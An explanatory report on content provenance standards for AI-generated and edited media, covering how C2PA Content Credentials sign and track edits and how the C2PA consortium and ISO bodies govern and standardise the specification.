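# Standards Bodies and the Slow Progress toward Interoperable AI Provenance

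## What provenance standards are and who writes them

Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and what people and software did to it afterwards. Provenance standards are shared rules for writing that record, attaching it to a photo, video, sound recording or document, and checking it later. Cameras were storing the date and exposure settings inside image files long before generative AI. AI systems now make and alter pictures that many people cannot tell from camera images, and several governments have begun to require AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

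The best-known provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of mainly technology and media companies formed in 2021. Its signed records are called Content Credentials. Other organisations also work on provenance standards, including ISO, which issued the C2PA text as a draft international standard in January 2025. The recurring difficulty is interoperability, because independently built systems often cannot read, trust and interpret each other's records in the same way.

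### One photograph

A newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. An editor uses an AI tool to remove a passer-by from the edge of the frame. The newspaper posts the edited picture on a social media site, where a reader sees it on her phone and wants to know what she is looking at.

For her to find out, the camera has to record, as it takes the picture, that a camera took it and when. Some cameras already do this. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* has the camera sign still photos in C2PA's format as it takes them, but as of December 2026 it does not cover video.

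The editing program then has to check the camera's record, copy it into the new file and add a statement that an AI tool changed the picture, which C2PA's format has a field for. Because the pixels have changed, the program also has to tie the new record to the new version and sign it. The edited file does not usually contain the original photo, so the reader's phone cannot recheck the camera's record against the original pixels, as C2PA concedes in its public explainer. The phone has to rely on a note that the editing program checked the record.

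Next, the social media site has to pass the record on. Sites commonly shrink and recompress pictures, which creates a different file. So the site must either keep the original available or write a new record that lists the newspaper's version as its source.

Last, the reader needs a validator, which is software that finds the record, checks it, compares the signer with a list of accepted ones and displays the statements as words or an icon. If everyone has done their part, she learns that a camera took the picture on a certain afternoon and that an AI tool later changed it, but not whether the caption names the right town. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), stresses that valid provenance data does not prove that the content is true.

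The record can also have gaps. If someone at the newspaper crops the photo in an old program that ignores Content Credentials, then opens it in one that supports them, nothing in the file will describe the crop. According to C2PA, whoever signs next still implicitly vouches for the crop.

### Hashes, signatures, watermarks and fingerprints

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual method in C2PA's format, produces a 256-bit hash whether the file is a thumbnail or a feature film. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash, so anyone who has a photo's hash can tell whether a given file is that exact photo.

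A digital signature ties a hash to a signer. The signer has two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. The camera computes the signature from the hash and its private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key made the signature and that the hash is unchanged. In C2PA's format, the software hashes the statements as well as the picture and signs the collected hashes. C2PA calls the whole signed bundle a manifest. Changing either the picture or the statements makes the check fail.

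That check shows which key made the signature, but not who holds the key. The signer also needs a certificate, a small signed file in which an issuer, or certification authority, confirms who holds a public key. Secure websites use certificates too. C2PA notes in an older explainer that before an issuer gives c2pa.org a certificate, it verifies that the applicant controls that domain name. For Content Credentials, issuers now certify products, such as cameras and editing programs, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. The validator holds a trust list of issuers and looks for a chain of signatures leading back to one of them.

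All of this is normally stored as metadata in the same file as the picture. Ordinary metadata, such as the Exif fields where cameras store their settings, is unsigned, and anyone can rewrite it. A signature makes rewriting detectable but does not prevent the record from being removed, and a screenshot of the picture does not include it.

A watermark is embedded in the content itself. It can be a visible logo, which is easy to remove or fake, but invisible watermarks matter most for provenance. An encoder shifts pixel values by amounts too small to notice, and a matching decoder recovers the pattern, often even after compression or resizing. The mark can hold little data, so it may contain only an identification number that points to a fuller record on a server. Detection is probabilistic, and decoders sometimes miss a mark or report one that isn't there. Someone who works out the method can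 also add the mark to other images. Keeping the method private makes forgery harder but prevents outsiders from checking for the mark themselves.

A company computes a fingerprint from a file's content and stores it in a database, without adding anything to the file. To check a picture later, the company computes that picture's fingerprint and looks for a match. An ordinary hash changes completely with every edit, so it can't be used to find altered copies. Fingerprinting systems therefore often use a "soft" hash, which stays the same or nearly the same after small changes. Two different pictures can share a soft hash, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches.

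### Four conditions of interoperability

Interoperability between a newspaper and a reader's phone depends on four separate conditions, and a system that meets only three of them can leave the reader with no provenance information.

Software that receives a file must be able to find the provenance record and decode it. A written specification can help most with this requirement. C2PA reused established parts where it could, including the X.509 certificates behind secure websites, so that existing software could adopt the format easily. Even so, the specification defines five ways of tying a record to a file, because long videos and small stills need different treatment. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) also says that a device with limited resources may implement only a subset of the rules. One product that follows the specification could therefore write a file that another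 cannot fully process.

The validation software also has to accept the signer. A signature can be mathematically valid and still come from an issuer that the software does not list. For example, C2PA has replaced its interim trust list with an official one under stricter rules. Validators may still accept signatures that depend on the old list, but C2PA does not require them to, so the same photo can pass in one program and fail in another even though both follow the rules.

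The statements in a provenance record have to mean the same thing to whoever writes it and whoever reads it. C2PA calls these statements assertions, and it defines 20 standard ones and lets anyone add custom ones. A validator that meets an unfamiliar assertion can confirm that nobody has altered it but may be unable to explain it to the reader. Even when a record uses standard assertions correctly, an app can mislead readers by showing the same "AI" badge for a photo with a passer-by removed and for a wholly synthetic image of a flood. Young and colleagues call the current display of provenance information inconsistent and want C2PA to promote research-based design standards.

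Finally, provenance data has to stay with a file when it is shared. Some social media sites strip metadata when users upload a picture. C2PA addresses this by letting a watermark or fingerprint lead back to a copy of the record on a server. Young and colleagues also favour this approach, using a watermark as the link. It makes provenance harder to remove, but it brings back the earlier problems, since the reader's software now needs the right decoder and access to the right server.

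Specification writers can solve most of the parsing problem by themselves. Whether a signer is accepted depends on the people who run trust lists and build validators, and shared meaning depends on app designers as much as on the specification. Platforms largely determine whether provenance data survives, and no specification can force a platform to adopt it.

### Formal bodies and consortia

Most organisations that write provenance standards are either formal standards bodies, whose national members vote on standards, or consortia, in which companies and other organisations write a specification under their own rules.

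- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a formal body that joins 173 national standards organisations.
- The IEC is ISO's counterpart for electrical technology, and a joint committee of the two publishes JPEG Trust, which ISO's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025) describes as a framework for establishing trust in media.
- The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, issues non-binding standards that it calls Recommendations.
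- CEN and CENELEC are formal bodies for Europe.
- The IEEE, an engineers' association whose best-known standard is Wi-Fi, fits neither type neatly, because individuals or companies vote there and countries do not.
- The W3C is the consortium behind the main standards of the web, and it also writes formats for signed statements about people and organisations.
- C2PA is the consortium that writes the Content Credentials specification.
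- The Content Authenticity Initiative, one of the two projects from which C2PA grew, is a looser community that promotes the technology and, by the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, has more than 6,000 members.
- The IPTC is the news industry's standards body and has a committee on media provenance.

ISO and C2PA differ most clearly in who votes. ISO admits one organisation per country, and neither companies nor individuals can join. A company can take part only through its national body, which collects comments from interested parties at home before it votes. C2PA's members are the companies themselves. C2PA's *Membership* page lists eleven on the steering committee, including Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the BBC. OpenAI can therefore vote on the C2PA specification but not on the ISO version of it. Under the Joint Development Foundation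 agreement that members sign, each member has one vote however many staff it sends. C2PA's groups aim for consensus and, if they can't reach it, decide by a three-quarters majority.

Voting rights at C2PA depend on paid membership. C2PA's (2025) introduction for prospective members lists annual fees of $27,000 for a steering seat, which is by invitation, and $5,000 for general membership, plus the cost of Linux Foundation membership. Contributors pay nothing and can work on the text, but they cannot take part in votes that require a three-quarters majority. ISO has no comparable fee schedule for companies, but its full members sell the finished standards, which affects who reads them.

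C2PA publishes its specification free of charge under an open licence, and a company can build on it without joining. ISO's *Authenticity of Information* catalogue page offers the draft of the same Content Credentials standard, ISO 22144, for 132 Swiss francs. The German publisher DIN Media's *Authenticity of Information* (2025) listing has the 165-page document from €154.60. These prices matter to a small developer, or to a journalist who just wants to check a clause. But C2PA is less open than ISO while work is under way. C2PA members need approval to make public what happens in meetings, whereas ISO expects national bodies to show a draft to the widest possible range of people in their own countries before they vote.

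Patent rules follow a similar split, with exceptions. C2PA borrowed its policy from the W3C, whose participants agree to license the patents a standard needs royalty-free. A C2PA participant can withhold a patent only by giving notice before the group adopts the text. Under the policy that the ITU shares with ISO and the IEC, a patent holder may license for free or on "reasonable terms and conditions", which can include a fee. If the holder refuses both, the standard must not depend on the patent. CEN-CENELEC largely follows that model. Consortia also vary. At OASIS, each committee picks one of four sets of terms, according to its *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) Policy FAQ*. C2PA members' royalty-free promise covers the texts that C2PA adopts, so if ISO members added a feature from elsewhere, the looser ISO rule would presumably apply to it.

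The experience of WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video as evidence, suggests that consortia don't serve only their members. In *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025) describe how WITNESS joined C2PA at the start, helped write the coalition's guiding principles and came to co-chair a task force on threats and harms. They doubt that an older body with settled procedures would have given WITNESS such an opening. But they also credit its influence to early arrival, scarce expertise and enough money to keep attending, which most civil society groups lack.

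### Why companies go to ISO second

Companies start in a consortium because it is quicker to set up and they keep control of the text. The Joint Development Foundation, C2PA's legal home, advertises itself as a place to incubate a project before taking it to a larger organisation. C2PA planned on this from early on. The charter of its technical working group lists among the matters for the steering committee how best to move the specifications to "a formal SDO such as the W3C or ISO", SDO being short for standards development organisation. (The W3C is a consortium by the definition above, but an old and well-established one.)

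ISO mostly adds its name. Officials who write laws or buy equipment can cite an ISO number without having to explain or defend a private group of companies. For procurement, this motive is more plausible than documented, since C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification says only that regulators and government agencies could use it to set provenance standards. The legal motive is clearer. According to Young and colleagues' summary of California's AI Transparency Act, from January 2027 large online platforms must detect provenance data that follows widely used specifications "adopted by an established standards-setting body". C2PA calls itself a standards organisation, as does the report from Microsoft, one of its founding companies. A platform's lawyers might still dispute whether a consortium formed in 2021 is "established", but they would find it much harder to dispute that ISO is. Young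 and colleagues worry that the wording could also cover unsigned formats such as Exif and IPTC metadata, which anyone can edit.

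## How the C2PA consortium wrote and governs its specification

C2PA began on 22 February 2021 as a merger of two projects. Adobe led the Content Authenticity Initiative, which wanted to help photographers and artists claim authorship of their work. Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, which came out of the news business and attached signals to a broadcaster's output so that audiences could tell whether anyone had tampered with it. If the projects had stayed separate, a photo from an Adobe program might have needed one reader and a BBC clip another. C2PA (2021) announced that it would write a single set of technical specifications, while the two older projects went on promoting and testing the technology in their own communities. Arm, Intel and the photo-verification company Truepic joined Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft as founders.

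The Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation since 2019, supplies a legal entity, template agreements and a choice of patent policies, so C2PA's founders did not have to design an organisation. LF Decentralized Trust's *Introduction to Standards for OSS Projects* likens this arrangement to a standards organisation "in a box". The Joint Development Foundation also had the right to submit specifications to ISO, which C2PA later needed.

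C2PA published a draft specification on 1 September 2021. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* reports that the writing took eight months, so some of the work must have preceded the February announcement. The group also had the initiative's 2020 white paper to build on. Anyone could comment on the draft, anonymously if they wished. C2PA dates version 1.0 to December 2021 and announced it the following month (C2PA, 2022).

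### Inside a manifest

When the photographer takes the picture of the flooded street, the camera's software writes several assertions. One is a list of actions, which has to start with either "created", for something new, or "opened", for something that already existed. The camera writes "created" and adds the time and a code meaning that a device captured the picture. Other assertions may name the camera maker or the lens, or hold a thumbnail.

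The camera must also write exactly one hard binding, an assertion that ties the manifest to the file with a hash of the file's bytes. The manifest usually sits inside that file, so the hash has to skip it. Since version 2.2, according to C2PA's change list, the hash may also skip sections that hold ordinary metadata, so anyone can rewrite a caption stored there without breaking the check.

The next part is the claim, a short document that lists the assertions with a hash of each. It lists the assertions that the signing product created separately from those the product gathered elsewhere. The camera signs only the claim, but through the hashes the signature also covers the assertions and the picture. An outside time-stamping service can add a signed time, and C2PA keeps a separate trust list for such services.

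The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest. The camera places it in a container called a manifest store, in a format that ISO had already standardised for JPEG files. The store can be embedded in the picture or kept in a separate "sidecar" file, which helps with file types that have no room for it.

The newspaper's editor then opens the photo in a program with an AI removal tool. The program copies the camera's manifest into the new file's store and writes a second one. The second manifest's action list starts with "opened" and identifies the camera's version as the parent. Another action records the removal of the passer-by, with the time, the program's name and version, and a code for AI involvement. The program then hashes the altered picture, builds a new claim and signs it with its own key. If a newsroom system later crops the picture, it adds a third manifest in the same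 way. A validator can compare only the last manifest's hash with the picture, however many manifests the file contains.

A picture can also have several sources. If the editor pasted in a different sky, the program would list the sky as a component, not a parent. If the program itself called an AI generator to make the sky and got back a picture without a manifest, it may declare the sky AI-generated on its own authority. If the sky has a manifest, the program has to refer to that manifest instead, and a file that contains both the reference and the declaration fails validation.

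Later tools can delete some assertions but cannot rewrite any. C2PA gives the example of a human rights organisation that receives footage of police violence and removes information about the person who filmed it. The original signature remains valid because it covers the claim, which keeps the hash of the deleted assertion. The tool must record the deletion in its own claim, so a viewer can see what type of information was removed. C2PA forbids tools to delete the action list or the hard binding.

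The code for AI involvement is less settled than the cryptography. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide for developers, takes its codes from the IPTC's vocabulary. One code, `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, is for a picture that a model created entirely, without existing media as its main input. Another, `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`, is for a picture that a model corrected or enhanced. The flood photo fits the second definition, but the guide's example of an AI tool enhancing an existing picture uses `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. C2PA may mean that the code describes only what the tool added. Even so, two careful developers could choose different codes for the same edit, and an app that checks only the code could present the newspaper's photo as entirely AI-generated.

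An AI company can now name the model in an AI disclosure assertion and list the prompt, reference images and settings behind a generated picture as ingredients. These details are optional, so readers cannot infer anything from a missing model name.

### Ten versions in under five years

C2PA deprecates a feature when it wants tools to stop writing it but validators to keep reading it. Most of the table below comes from C2PA's change list. C2PA was citing version 2.4 by 30 July 2026. On 31 July, C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) described the AI disclosure assertion as new. The change list up to 2.3 does not include that assertion, so it probably arrived with 2.4.

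| Version | Date | What C2PA changed | Older files and validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2021 | First release | – |
| 1.1 | September 2022 | A second, more secure way of hashing video files | Tools could still use the original video hash |
| 1.2 | October 2022 | DNG and TIFF pictures; a field for the source of each action, including AI | Validators built for 1.0 or 1.1 do not know the new field |
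| 1.3 | April 2023 | New versions of the action and ingredient assertions; a way to mark part of a picture; WebP, GIF and AVI | Deprecated the original video hash |
| 1.4 | November 2023 | Office documents, e-books and fonts; compressed manifests | Earlier validators lack support for compressed manifests |
| 2.0 | January 2024 | Default trust list for hardware and software; new form of claim; no more people or organisations as "actors" | Removed the original video hash, so a validator built only for 2.0 need not support it |
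| 2.1 | September 2024 | Fixes for publicly disclosed security flaws; compulsory "created" or "opened" action; compulsory checks on ingredients | If a tool deletes part of an ingredient's record, only the new ingredient assertion passes validation |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Online lookup of manifests through watermarks and fingerprints; multi-part photos | The C2PA trust list applies only to certificates with a new marking for Content Credentials |
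| 2.3 | December 2025 | Live video, plain text and Ogg Vorbis sound; optional declaration of the version used | Deprecated earlier action and ingredient assertions |
| 2.4 | By July 2026 | Probably the AI disclosure assertion | Validators may skip an assertion they do not know |

C2PA recommends, but does not require, that old files keep working: its specification says validators "should" read deprecated features. A validator must fully support only one version of the specification. When it meets a feature from another version, it may process the rest of the manifest as if that feature were absent. Two products can therefore both comply and show different histories for the same file. C2PA advises developers to tell users when their software can interpret only part of a manifest. Since version 2.3, a tool can also state which version it wrote to, which should make such disagreements easier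 to diagnose.

Some features did not last long. C2PA introduced a special manifest for time-stamps in September 2024 and replaced it in May 2025. "Data boxes", a way of storing arbitrary data in a manifest, lasted about two years. An online service can adopt such changes fairly easily, but a camera maker has to persuade owners to install new software on cameras it has already sold.

Officials can also fall behind on changes to the specification. In January 2026, C2PA noticed that an EU consultation referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions", meaning statements about whether others may mine a work for data or train AI on it. C2PA had removed its training and data mining assertion two years earlier, in version 2.0. It had to clarify that no such standard assertion exists, according to its *News* page.

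### Who decides

Changes to the specification start in C2PA's technical working group, which adopts a draft, works on it and approves the finished version. The steering committee then votes on whether to publish it. C2PA's members sign the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (October 2025), which contains the current rules and requires at least 30 days between the working group's approval and the steering committee's.

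That month is a company's last chance to exclude a patent from its royalty-free promise. The promise carries over to later versions that use the patented technique in much the same way. It also still covers anything already in a draft when a company leaves, so a company cannot escape it by helping write its own invention into the standard and then resigning before the final vote.

General members vote in the working groups but have no seat on the steering committee. The committee also admits new members, approves working groups and changes to their charters, and can expel a member. Under the agreement, the chair judges whether the committee has reached consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition. If it has not, the three-quarters rule applies to the active voting members. With all eleven steering members active, a proposal needs nine votes, and any three companies can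 block it.

The 2025 agreement also changed who counts as active. Under an older version, a member had to have attended half of the last four meetings. Now one meeting, one vote or one proposal in the past three months is enough. This probably brings more occasional participants into the total, and for anyone in the total, not voting has the same effect as voting against.

The older agreement let members appeal decisions in general, but the new one allows appeals only over procedural errors and within 30 days. The chair leads the steering committee and also rules on appeals about it.

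None of these steps includes public comment, so C2PA's rules allow it to publish a new version without asking the public. A working group can invite outsiders to take part only by a vote, and the outsiders must sign an agreement that licenses their suggestions. In practice, C2PA has often consulted more widely than its rules require. It released version 2.1 as a public draft, according to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, a companion specification. When Rosenthol (2025), of Adobe, announced version 2.2 on a W3C mailing list, he pointed readers to a "completely revamped" public explainer that drew on outside comments.

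### The AI companies and platforms arrive

For its first three years, C2PA's steering committee included few of the companies whose AI models and websites now matter most to provenance. Microsoft and Adobe, which also offer generative AI, belonged from the start. Twitter joined in May 2021, Sony in March 2022 and the advertising group Publicis in June 2023. In 2024, Google joined on 8 February, OpenAI on 7 May, Meta on 5 September and Amazon on 12 September. These last four therefore had no vote on the committee when C2PA issued version 2.0 in January 2024. That version was the largest break with earlier ones, and it stopped recording who made a file.

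Google and OpenAI joined the committee in time for version 2.1 and its security fixes. On the day it joined, OpenAI also introduced technology to help researchers identify content from its own products, which it described in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. It has since opened a verification tool to the public. C2PA described Meta and Amazon as already committed to Content Credentials. It is hard to establish what any of these companies argued for inside the committee because C2PA limits disclosure of what happens in meetings.

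TikTok moved from general member to steering committee member on 27 July 2026. C2PA (2026) credits it with labelling more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own labels, so it is not a count of files with a readable manifest. TikTok also promised a guide and an in-app hub to explain AI-generated content to its users.

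Some companies have also moved to lower membership tiers. Of the seven on the steering committee when C2PA published its 2021 draft, only Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and Truepic remain. C2PA now lists Arm as a general member, and Intel and X (formerly Twitter) as non-voting contributors. The BBC is the only news organisation left on the committee, although the Associated Press, Bloomberg and the Japanese broadcaster NHK are general members.

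### Speed or control

Supporters of this arrangement can point out that C2PA released a public draft about six months after its founding and version 1.0 before the end of the same year. When outsiders disclosed security flaws, the group could respond with a new version without waiting for national bodies to vote. Developers pay nothing for the text or for members' essential patents, unless a member has excluded one. The charter also requires the technical group to oversee at least one open-source implementation of each specification. This is useful because working code exposes rules that nobody can follow and gives other developers something to test their products against.

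C2PA reports more than 500 members, but its membership page lists only 48 with voting rights, made up of 37 general members and the eleven on the steering committee. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI hold six of the eleven committee seats, and all six offer generative AI. Critics can object that these companies are helping to decide what AI companies must disclose about their own output. The six cannot pass a proposal on their own, because it needs nine votes, but any three of them can block one, such as a proposal to make the AI disclosure assertion compulsory. There is no public evidence that they have done this, though given the limits on disclosure, there might be none even if they had.

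The annual fee is a smaller barrier to a steering committee seat than the need for an invitation. C2PA offers a non-profit rate, but no company or charity can buy a seat that the committee has not offered. A dissatisfied member could copy the openly licensed specification and start a rival standard. But it would have to persuade camera makers, software companies and platforms to support a second format, which the 2021 merger was meant to avoid.

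### What WITNESS won and did not win

WITNESS, the human rights group, is a general member of C2PA, so it can vote in working groups but not on whether C2PA publishes a text. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, both of WITNESS, wrote the fullest account of the group's work in C2PA. They took part in that work and are judging their own efforts, though they are fairly frank about the limits.

WITNESS had worked since 2012 on ProofMode, a tool that helps people capture and verify digital evidence, and had contributed to the 2020 white paper. It also helped write the guiding principles, which cover privacy, misuse and the needs of users around the world. The principles were useful in technical arguments because, when a proposed feature threatened people's privacy, WITNESS could cite a text that every member had endorsed instead of reopening the debate about values.

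It also persuaded C2PA to set up the Threats and Harms Task Force, which looks for security weaknesses and ways people might abuse the technology. WITNESS led the task force's harm assessment, drawing on consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. The assessment lists 38 possible harms in four groups: denial of important services, violations of human rights, damage to society and democracy, and physical or emotional injury. It proposes precautions for each harm, some for the specification and others for the people who use it. C2PA's user interface guidance addresses the privacy concerns by recommending ways to give creators control over the personal information in their manifests.

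That guidance is not binding, however, so a company can ignore it and still follow the specification. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory worry that companies may cite the guidance's existence as proof that they have dealt with human rights. In June 2025 they thought it too early to tell whether C2PA would give the listed harms real weight against commercial pressure.

WITNESS had also not obtained the review body it wanted, one independent of the companies that build the products, the certificate issuers and C2PA itself. This body would examine products that meet the technical rules but break the law, violate human rights or defeat the purpose of Content Credentials, and could recommend revoking their certificates. The certification programme that C2PA launched in late 2025 has a much narrower aim, which C2PA (2026) describes as helping to ensure that products with a Content Credentials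 badge handle provenance data accurately.

In August 2026 WITNESS was still publishing warnings about the technology. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from WITNESS's report on privacy. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and gives her name, email address and country when she installs it. She later captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it anonymously to investigative reporters. WITNESS is concerned that the provenance technology could reveal who she is, even though she has not used AI. It wanted an independent body to judge products like this, which could pass every technical check and still expose their users.

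## The ISO route for Content Credentials and JPEG Trust

C2PA's steering committee can publish a new version of its specification without outside approval. Making the same text an ISO standard requires the votes of national standards bodies, most of which had no part in writing it. The text reached ISO in autumn 2024 as project 22144. On 28 October 2026, ISO 22144 was still a draft and the project was on hold, although people often write as if Content Credentials were already an ISO standard.

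JPEG Trust, a related project from the committee behind the JPEG image format, has progressed further. It uses most of C2PA's data structures, and ISO and the IEC published its first part in January 2025.

### Seven stages and two tests

ISO and the IEC develop standards in seven stages, set out in a rulebook that took effect on 5 October (ISO/IEC, 2026). In the preliminary stage, a committee explores an idea that is not ready for a formal proposal. In the proposal stage, its members vote on whether to start work. In the preparatory stage, a working group of experts writes a text, and in the committee stage, national bodies comment on it as a committee draft (CD). In the enquiry stage, every full member of ISO, including those not on the committee, can vote on a draft international standard (DIS). The approval stage usually follows, with a final two-month yes-or-no vote in which voters may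 raise only editorial points. The seventh stage is publication.

Countries join a committee either as participating members, which must vote on its draft international standards, or as observers. A draft passes if, excluding abstentions, at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

Suppose a committee has 22 participating members. Two abstain, 15 vote for a draft and five vote against, so the draft passes the first test with 75% in favour. Twelve countries outside the committee also vote, seven for and five against. The draft then fails the second test, because ten of the 32 votes, or 31%, are against it. If two opponents had switched sides, it would have passed with exactly a quarter against. If the same two had abstained instead, it would still have failed, because eight out of 30 is nearly 27%.

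The second test is usually harder. If only participating members voted, a draft with 70% support would pass the first test and fail the second. The two-thirds rule decides the result only when countries outside the committee support a draft more than the committee's members do. According to ISO, a draft that fails either test goes back to the committee for further study and revision.

### The fast track

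Until October 2026, an organisation with a finished specification could ask ISO to skip the early stages and put the text straight to the DIS vote. This suited C2PA, which had already spent more than three years writing and revising its text. The drawback is that national bodies first see the document when it is finished. They can comment and vote no, but have no working group in which to change it line by line before the vote.

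ISO (2026) told its members in May that a new "Adoption Process" would replace the fast track and a similar procedure in JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. The new rules separate proposals by "Recognized Submitters" from those by committees and liaison organisations (outside groups that can take part in a committee's work but not vote).

C2PA's legal home, the Joint Development Foundation, has had the right to submit specifications to JTC 1 since 2020. But ISO 22144 went to a different committee, ISO/TC 171/SC 2, which works on document file formats and is best known for PDF. C2PA is a category A liaison to that committee, the category with the fullest access. The public entries for the project do not list who formally proposed it.

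ISO lists 22 participating members and 13 observers for SC 2, which has an American secretariat and a working group on content provenance, WG 13. The experts overlap with C2PA's. Rosenthol of Adobe, who announced C2PA's version 2.2, also presents proposals in the PDF Association, the PDF industry's trade body. When the association and the ISO groups met in London in May 2026, Adobe lent the rooms for most of the week, as the PDF Association's *Cheers from London!* (2026) records. Companies can also join the ISO discussions, without a vote, through the PDF Association instead of their national body. The association's members may attend WG 13's international meetings if they tell the liaison officer first, according to its *TC171 SC2 US WG13 Content Provenance*.

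### How ISO 22144 stalled

DIN, the German member of ISO, dates the start of the ISO project to 28 October 2024. By January 2025 ISO had issued the 165-page draft, which DIN listed as ISO/DIS 22144. The project went from registration to a national vote in three months, the kind of speed the fast track is meant to allow.

The Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T) voted against the draft because of its references to other standards. Its *Standards Committee Activities 2025* (2025) lists a "No" with comments, dated 19 March 2025. The draft cited a version of Dublin Core, a basic vocabulary for describing documents, that Dublin Core's maintainers call somewhat out of date. It also gave dates for some standards but not others, and ASIS&T wondered whether it should cite the newest edition of the PNG image format. ASIS&T thought the technical details were fine and raised no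 objection to C2PA's cryptography or trust model. The association seems to vote no fairly readily over references. A month later it voted against a standard for archival paper because it wanted the text to cite three more documents.

ASIS&T is not a national body, so its "No" was not itself an ISO vote. It saw the draft because SC 2 shares documents with another ISO committee, TC 46/SC 9, which deals with identifying and describing information. ASIS&T does not name the country whose position it was advising on. It was most likely the United States, since ASIS&T is American and its *TC46 Ballot Reminder* (2025), about a different standard, sets its deadline in US Eastern time. Even then, ASIS&T would have been one of several advisers on the country's single vote. A separate American group follows WG 13 and works on ISO 22144 directly. There is no public record of how the United States voted.

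By July 2025, DIN had relabelled the ISO project as ISO/CD 22144, which would put the text back at the committee stage. DIN's entry was the same a year later. ISO's catalogue, however, has shown the text as a draft international standard (DIS) in the enquiry phase. The PDF Association's *Current ISO work related to PDF*, updated on 28 October 2026, also lists it as a DIS, but it is the only project in the table with "On Hold" in the column where others have a ballot or a review date.

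Neither the vote count nor the reason for the hold is public. A failed vote would send a draft back to its committee, so DIN's new label is consistent with a failed vote but does not prove there was one. WG 13 reviewed the project's status at the London meetings, but the PDF Association reported nothing about the outcome.

The delay is a problem even if ISO eventually publishes the text, because a draft from January 2025 cannot include anything C2PA added in versions 2.2 to 2.4. In the same week that WG 13 discussed the stalled draft, C2PA's chair was at another London meeting explaining the new features of 2.4. If ISO published the old draft, officials who cited it would be relying on a specification that C2PA had already superseded. If SC 2 updated the draft instead, national bodies would presumably want to review it again.

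Under the new rules, ISO also automatically cancels any project that isn't approved within 36 months, though an international standard may get one extension of up to 12 months. If the 36 months run from DIN's start date, ISO 22144 would have until October 2027, or October 2028 with the extension, but ISO has allowed for transition arrangements and may count differently.

ISO 32008, which adapts Content Credentials to PDF files, depends on ISO 22144. According to DIN, the project began on 1 November 2024, when ISO planned it as a technical specification, a less formal type of document than a full standard. It has since become a candidate for a full standard. *ISO/CD 32008*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS, lists a comment period ending in August 2025, and the PDF Association's table lists a committee consultation closing on 9 July 2026. The scope on the ISS page refers to the Content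 Credentials format "as formalized in ISO 22144". Such wording may help explain why people think ISO 22144 is finished.

ISO's most famous fast-track dispute was over Microsoft's Office Open XML (OOXML), the format behind modern Word and Excel files. Opponents objected partly because ISO had already standardised a rival document format. The draft failed its fast-track vote in September 2007. Under JTC 1's rules, countries then met to work through the comments and had 30 days afterwards to change their votes. The draft passed in 2008 with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against, Quality Digest reported, and the result was public. ISO 22144 is outside JTC 1, and a failed draft there goes back to its committee instead of getting a second count within months. The disputes also differ in substance, because JPEG Trust, the obvious alternative to ISO 22144, is built on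 C2PA's own format.

### What JPEG Trust adds

WG 1, the JPEG working group of SC 29, develops JPEG Trust, the ISO/IEC 21617 family of standards. SC 29 is a subcommittee of JTC 1 that writes standards for coding pictures, sound and video. It has 30 participating members and 18 observers, and about 80 experts take part in a typical JPEG meeting. The table also includes ISO/IEC 26080-1, a vocabulary that SC 29 is preparing.

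| Project | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 22144 | Content Credentials | Draft international standard, on hold (October 2026) |
| ISO 32008 | Content Credentials in PDF | Committee draft, consultation closed July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 21617-1, first edition | JPEG Trust core | Published January 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 21617-1, second edition | The same, with rights and attribution | Text complete, awaiting publication (July 2026) |
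| ISO/IEC 21617-2 | Trust profiles and reports | Final draft (July 2026) |
| ISO/IEC 21617-3 | Watermarking | Draft international standard (July 2026) |
| ISO/IEC 21617-4 | Reference software | Draft international standard (July 2026) |
| ISO/IEC 26080-1 | Vocabulary for media authenticity | Committee draft, comment period closed |

Most of the JPEG Trust entries come from the meeting reports of the group's communication chair, collected in *About Antonio Pinheiro* (Pinheiro, 2026). In April 2026 he wrote that the second edition had recently appeared, but in July he described it as still awaiting publication. The later report is probably right. The watermarking part has moved faster. JPEG (2026) announced that this part had reached the committee draft stage in January, and by April it was out for the Draft International Standard (DIS) vote.

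JPEG Trust adds a way to decide whether a file's record, once a validator has checked it, is good enough for a particular purpose. The draft second edition (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes three steps. For the newspaper's photo of the flooded street, software first gathers facts, called trust indicators, from the manifests, the ordinary metadata and the picture itself. It then applies a trust profile, a set of rules written by some community, such as a rule that the signing certificate must be valid and must not be a test certificate. Finally, it produces a trust report with a sentence or a score for each rule. A sample report in the draft lists a camera picture as unchanged since its creation and gives its location as China, based on its GPS data.

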